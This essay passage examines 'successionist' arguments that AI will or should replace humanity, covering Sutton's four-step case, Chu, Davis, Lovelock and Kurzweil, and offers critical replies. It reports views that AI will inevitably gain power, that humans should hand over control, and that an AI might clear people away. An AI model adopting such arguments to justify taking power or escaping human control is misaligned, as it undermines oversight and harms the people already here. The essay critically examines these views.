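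Lovelock's forecast becomes a value judgment when he assumes that the universe favours understanding. On that assumption, humans mattered because they were the first to understand the universe, and they should make way gracefully for beings who understand it better. "We have played our part," he wrote. He thought the cyborgs would keep people around in a "peaceful retirement", because living things help to keep the planet cool as the Sun brightens. Dorobantu replies that the brightening Sun won't be a danger for hundreds of millions of years, and that superintelligent machines might find a better way to deal with it. They could also keep every species except humans, who have done more than any other species to warm the planet.

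Ray Kurzweil, who plotted Modis's milestones, expects people to merge with their machines. He predicts that the merged intelligence will then spread through the universe and turn its "dumb" matter into "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence", which he calls the universe's ultimate destiny. The words "sublime" and "destiny" express his approval of this outcome, but someone else could consider a universe full of computers a waste.

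In Kurzweil's version, humans don't have to be replaced, because their successors are upgraded people. Dorobantu doubts that these successors would still be human in any useful sense. Kurzweil's answer is that humans are the species that seeks to go beyond its limits, but by that standard a machine that sought to go beyond its own limits would be human too, even if it had no human ancestors.

### A mission and a bootloader

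Ted Chu, a former chief economist of General Motors, openly moves from fact to value. In *What Is the Singularity?*, Chu (2014) complains that the usual idea of a singularity is neutral and so gives nobody a reason to work towards it. He thinks the posthuman future is highly desirable and that bringing it about "should be our mission". In his view, trying to maximise human happiness goes against the "will" of the universe, which is for humans to complete "the transitory role of our species".

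Chu puts "will" in quotation marks, but his argument depends on the word meaning something. If the universe wants nothing, people can't disobey it by trying to be happy. Even in his account, a transitory role need not end in extinction. He imagines cosmic beings explaining the new world to humans in metaphors and keeping them alive, which would be far less of a burden than a goldfish is to us.

A newer version compares humans to a bootloader, a small program that starts a computer, loads the main system and then has nothing left to do. In 2014 Elon Musk wrote that he hoped humans were not just the "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and in 2025 he wrote that it increasingly looked as if they were. In *The Silicon Man*, an essay in Arena, Ginevra Lily Davis argues that this role could be the meaning of human life. Davis reasons from biological function. Nobody designed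 a finch's beak, but its purpose is to crack nuts, because that is why such beaks exist and what finches use them for. Likewise, Davis suggests that "man evolved to mine the silicon", since producing superintelligence could be humans' purpose if it turns out to be the most important thing they ever produce.

Comparing humans' role in creating superintelligence to a finch's beak gets the biology wrong. Finches have strong beaks because earlier finches with strong beaks ate better and left more young. The computers that early humans' remote descendants would build could not have helped early humans leave more children. Natural selection can't favor a trait because of an effect that hasn't happened yet, so superintelligence could be the most important result of human evolution without being what humans evolved for.

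Davis acknowledges that a purpose may not be worth having. She cites philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment in which people learn that aliens bred them for food. This would explain why humans exist and what they are for, but hardly anyone would accept it as the meaning of life. She thinks creating superintelligence is a better purpose because superintelligence is grand, learns from everything people have written, and might discover a meaning that humans are too limited to find. She concedes that the last reason is a bet. It also means that the people who make the sacrifice would never learn whether it was worth it.

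### Sutton's four steps

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, makes the most careful case for expecting succession. He won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from the rewards its actions bring. He is also trying to build the kind of successor he predicts. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton left the company Keen to develop an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

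Sutton divides cosmic history into the ages of particles, stars, replicators and design. A replicator can make copies without anyone understanding how it works. People, for example, have always produced intelligent children without knowing what intelligence is. Designed things have makers who understand them and can therefore change them faster and in more ways. In slides for an earlier talk, *Creating Human-level AI*, Sutton places the change from replicators to design at the arrival of AI.

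Today's AI fits poorly into Sutton's division between replicators and designed things. Dwarkesh Patel, interviewing Sutton in 2025, pointed out that we don't fully understand the machines that may gain so much power. Anyone who has a neural network's weights can also copy it exactly, so by Sutton's definition it looks more like an excellent replicator than something designed.

In the interview, published as Patel's *Richard Sutton*, Sutton gave a four-step argument for succession:

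1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

He concluded that succession to AI, or to humans augmented by AI, is inevitable. Patel accepted all four steps.

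People could stay in charge even if researchers came to understand intelligence and built minds far better than their own. The fourth step rules this out, so the argument depends mostly on that step. Humans' power over other animals is good evidence for it, but history within our own species gives it less support. For example, physicists built the atomic bomb, but politicians and generals decided what to do with it.

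Sutton defines intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, but a reader's comment on the discussion page *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* argues that the goals need not be the machine's own: "An intelligent servant is quite conceivable". Sutton gives a possible answer in his slides, where he warns that superintelligent slaves would become superintelligent adversaries. However, he defines a slave as someone who works against their will, so the warning doesn't apply to a machine that wants to help. His argument doesn't settle whether engineers can reliably build such a machine.

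The first step gives the fourth some support. A company or army that lets AI make its decisions may beat one that waits for human approval. If so, and if nobody can enforce a rule against this, each has a reason to hand over more control, even if all of them would rather that nobody did. But such a rule requires much less than agreement on how to run the world. Governments that agreed on little else agreed in 1987 to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. AI would be harder to limit, because it is worth far more money and, as Sutton notes in his slides, too many independent groups can work on it, but this does not show that an agreement is impossible.

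"Inevitable" is too strong, because the argument needs all four steps to be true. If each step had a 90 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be about 66 per cent. In his slides, Sutton put the probability of human-level AI alone at about 90 per cent rather than higher, partly because humanity might destroy itself first. By 2025 he was calling all four steps "clear and sure to happen".

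Sutton's prediction could also come true without anyone being replaced. Someone with a brain implant in 2060 might count as an augmented human, and the prediction would be met if such people ran the world.

### From "will" to "should"

Sutton does not claim in any of the four steps that succession would be good, and he told Patel that it could turn out well or badly. His reasons for welcoming it are separate. People have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, so he thinks success would be a triumph for science and the humanities. He also thinks that the age of design is a great transition from the point of view of the universe, and that we should be proud of starting it.

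According to the abstract of his February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, AI can be viewed as the inevitable next step in the universe's development, "in which case it should be embraced". Here he again moves from describing the world to telling people how to respond, this time in a single sentence.

*Alignment and succession*, an essay from the blog No Set Gauge, objects that facts about how the universe works don't establish what ought to be true. (The essay calls this point Hume's fork, but philosophers usually call it the is–ought gap and use "Hume's fork" for a different distinction.) To get from a trend to a duty, Sutton and Chu need another premise, such as that people ought to continue whatever the universe has been doing. Hardly anyone would accept that premise in general, because the universe has also been growing colder and more disordered for billions of years, and people would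 then be obliged to continue that too.

Inevitability wouldn't make succession desirable either. Ageing has been inevitable for everyone so far, but doctors still try to delay it and make it less painful. If succession is certain, nobody needs to be persuaded to work for it, and if it isn't, its supporters have to show that it would be better than the alternatives.

The writer Daniel Faggella has tried to say what makes a future valuable, using a quality he calls "potentia". Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, summarises Faggella's view as a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. *Alignment and succession* replies that such abstractions give absurd results when someone maximises them. Maximising complexity, for example, would produce random noise on one standard definition. The essay also imagines a "forest successionist" who wants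 to replace real forests with plastic ones that are greener and have more birds. He can build something with more of any feature you mention, but you may still prefer the real forest.

Several readers thought the parable was unfair. One described a better forest, with enormous trees, streams, fruit and no mosquitoes, and said he would happily see it replace some existing forests, though he wanted to keep others because he also valued variety. He added that people might come to prefer an AI to themselves because it was kinder and wiser, without maximising anything. These replies show that a successor could be an improvement by ordinary human standards, but not that any particular AI would be one, or that an improvement has to replace what came before.

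Sutton also argues that humanity's record is poor enough to make him open to change. Patel replies that a Russian in 1900 could have had good reason to want the tsar gone and still have wanted to know what would come next.

### What a successor might lack

Dorobantu challenges the claim that the universe is primed to produce intelligence, as well as the moral drawn from it. If the claim were true, intelligence should be common by now, and some older civilisation should already be filling space with thinking machines. Astronomers have found no sign of this. Lovelock and Kurzweil both answer that humans are the first, though Kurzweil admits that this is very improbable. Another explanation is that intelligent life almost never arises, but then it is hard to call intelligence the universe's goal, and Dorobantu questions how one occurrence in so much space and time could be typical of anything.

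He also thinks the proposal misjudges human worth. In Christian teaching, humans bear the image of God, and God became human, which implies that people are "in a way enough" despite their limits. They can go beyond those limits through union with God, and need not become something else or produce a replacement. Readers who don't share his faith have no reason to accept this argument, but his moral warning doesn't depend on theology. If the spread of intelligence is the highest good, a person's value depends on how much they contribute to it, and someone who refuses to be augmented becomes an obstacle.

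Dorobantu's best objection is that a machine could outperform people at every task without feeling or understanding anything. If such machines replaced humanity, nobody would be left to enjoy the universe they had filled. Lovelock's and Kurzweil's arguments therefore depend on humanity's successors being conscious, an assumption that Dorobantu says the two seldom state clearly enough. He thinks the future may still need humans because they do have experiences.

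Successionists can accept this objection and say that only a conscious successor would be worthy. That condition would be hard to verify, because scientists have no agreed test for consciousness in machines. A mistake would also be impossible to correct, because the machines could go on talking fluently about their feelings and no conscious being would be left to discover that they had none.

The most prominent recent statement against posthumanism is also religious. In his May encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV (2026) discusses transhumanism and posthumanism among the narratives behind AI and contrasts them with an authentic "more than human" that comes through grace. LaPresse (2026) quotes the encyclical's description of a humanity that no machine "will ever be able to replace in its splendour". This claim is about human worth rather than what machines will be able to do, so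 the pope could be right about what would be lost even if Sutton is right about who will gain power.

### The people already here

Successionists who take the point of view of the universe tend to discuss species, but the people who would be replaced are individuals, many of them alive now. *Alignment and succession* argues that these people may legitimately protect themselves and their families even if someone "proved" that another arrangement was "more optimal". On this view, a person's right to go on living doesn't depend on being the best possible use of their atoms.

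Sutton would probably see this as entitlement. He told Patel that people should avoid feeling that, because they were here first, they should always have things their way. He also called it aggressive to insist that the future develop as one wishes. But wanting not to be killed or dispossessed is a much smaller demand than wanting to rule the galaxy forever because one's species got there first, which may well be entitlement. Building a successor to humanity also imposes one group's wishes on the future, far more than not building one does.

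A reader of the essay objected that if people may defend their own existence without justifying it, AI systems could claim the same right and take everything. Equal rights would partly answer this, because a right to defend what you have doesn't include a right to take other people's share. But the reader also noted that humans could lose power gradually without anyone violating their property rights.

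Respecting the claims of living people would not guarantee a human future either. If everyone freely chose to leave an AI behind instead of having children, humanity would end within about a century without anyone being forced out. Another reader felt no more attachment to the humans of 10,000 years from now than to a civilisation of machines. That view is consistent, but it has little bearing on a succession that people expect within decades, when most of today's children would still be alive.

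Sutton agrees that change should be voluntary and calls this very important, but it is hard to reconcile with his own argument. If nobody can prevent succession, those who object to it will live through it anyway, and if no institution can act for humanity, it is unclear who would protect them. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) asks where most people's consent comes into even the hopeful plans she hears in San Francisco. In one common plan, called "handover", humans survive in comfort while a benevolent AI decides where civilisation goes.

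Sutton and Davis both appeal to family feeling in answer. Sutton says we can choose whether to regard AIs as our offspring and celebrate their achievements. Davis compares humanity to the immigrants who landed at Ellis Island and gave up their old cultures for the sake of their children. But those immigrants chose to go, and many lived to see their children do well. Calling a machine a child doesn't change how it treats people, even if it may change how they feel about it. Davis herself expects that superintelligent AI could be indifferent to people and might clear them away as builders clear away an ant colony. Patel uses the comparison more practically. He thinks developers should try to teach AI to be honest and to refuse to do harm, as parents can teach their children even though they can't plan their children's lives.

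### A stage, an ending and a duty

Arguments about succession often conflate three claims: that humans are a stage in a longer process, that humans will end, and that humans should give way. Writers who call humanity a stage disagree about the other two claims.

| Writer | Will humans end? | Should they give way? |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Yes, as biological beings | Yes, since nothing important is lost |
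| Lovelock | Perhaps not, if the cyborgs keep them | Yes, and gladly |
| Kurzweil | They merge with machines | The question hardly arises |
| Chu | Left open | Yes, it is their mission |
| Sutton | Left open, but they lose first place | They should welcome it, and it should be voluntary |

A religious reading of Kurzweil accepts only the first claim. National Catholic Reporter's *The new stage of psychic evolution* takes up a suggestion by the Jesuit scholar Pierre Teilhard de Chardin that evolution is moving from bodies to mind and spirit. It treats humans as both the old stage and the new one, expects intelligent machines to bring out new abilities in people, and says the term "post-human" makes poor evolutionary sense.

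Biology also shows that a stage in evolution need not end when the next one begins. Some ancient fish gave rise to all land vertebrates, including us, yet fish still make up about half of all vertebrate species. In Panov's terms this link was weakly conservative, but land animals did not eliminate fish.

Predicting that humans will be replaced also does not imply that they have a duty to let it happen. Sutton wondered whether we might be like Neanderthals giving rise to *Homo sapiens*. Neanderthals were mostly our cousins rather than our ancestors, although many people today carry a little of their DNA. They died out about 40,000 years ago, while our own species was spreading across their territory. Even if a Neanderthal had foreseen this, and had known that our species would build cathedrals and develop vaccines, it would be strange to say that she had a duty to give up her home to the newcomers.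 Info-Tech Research Group's *Our Guest Robin Hanson Discusses* introduces Hanson as someone who thinks AI will almost certainly replace humans as a species. Someone could accept that forecast and still spend their life trying to prevent the replacement.

A duty to create successors does not have to include human extinction. *Alignment and succession* separates the view that humans should stop steering the future from the view that a world without any humans could be better than ours. Supporters of handover hold only the first view. They want humans to survive but give up control, so proving that humans will not go extinct does not answer their view.
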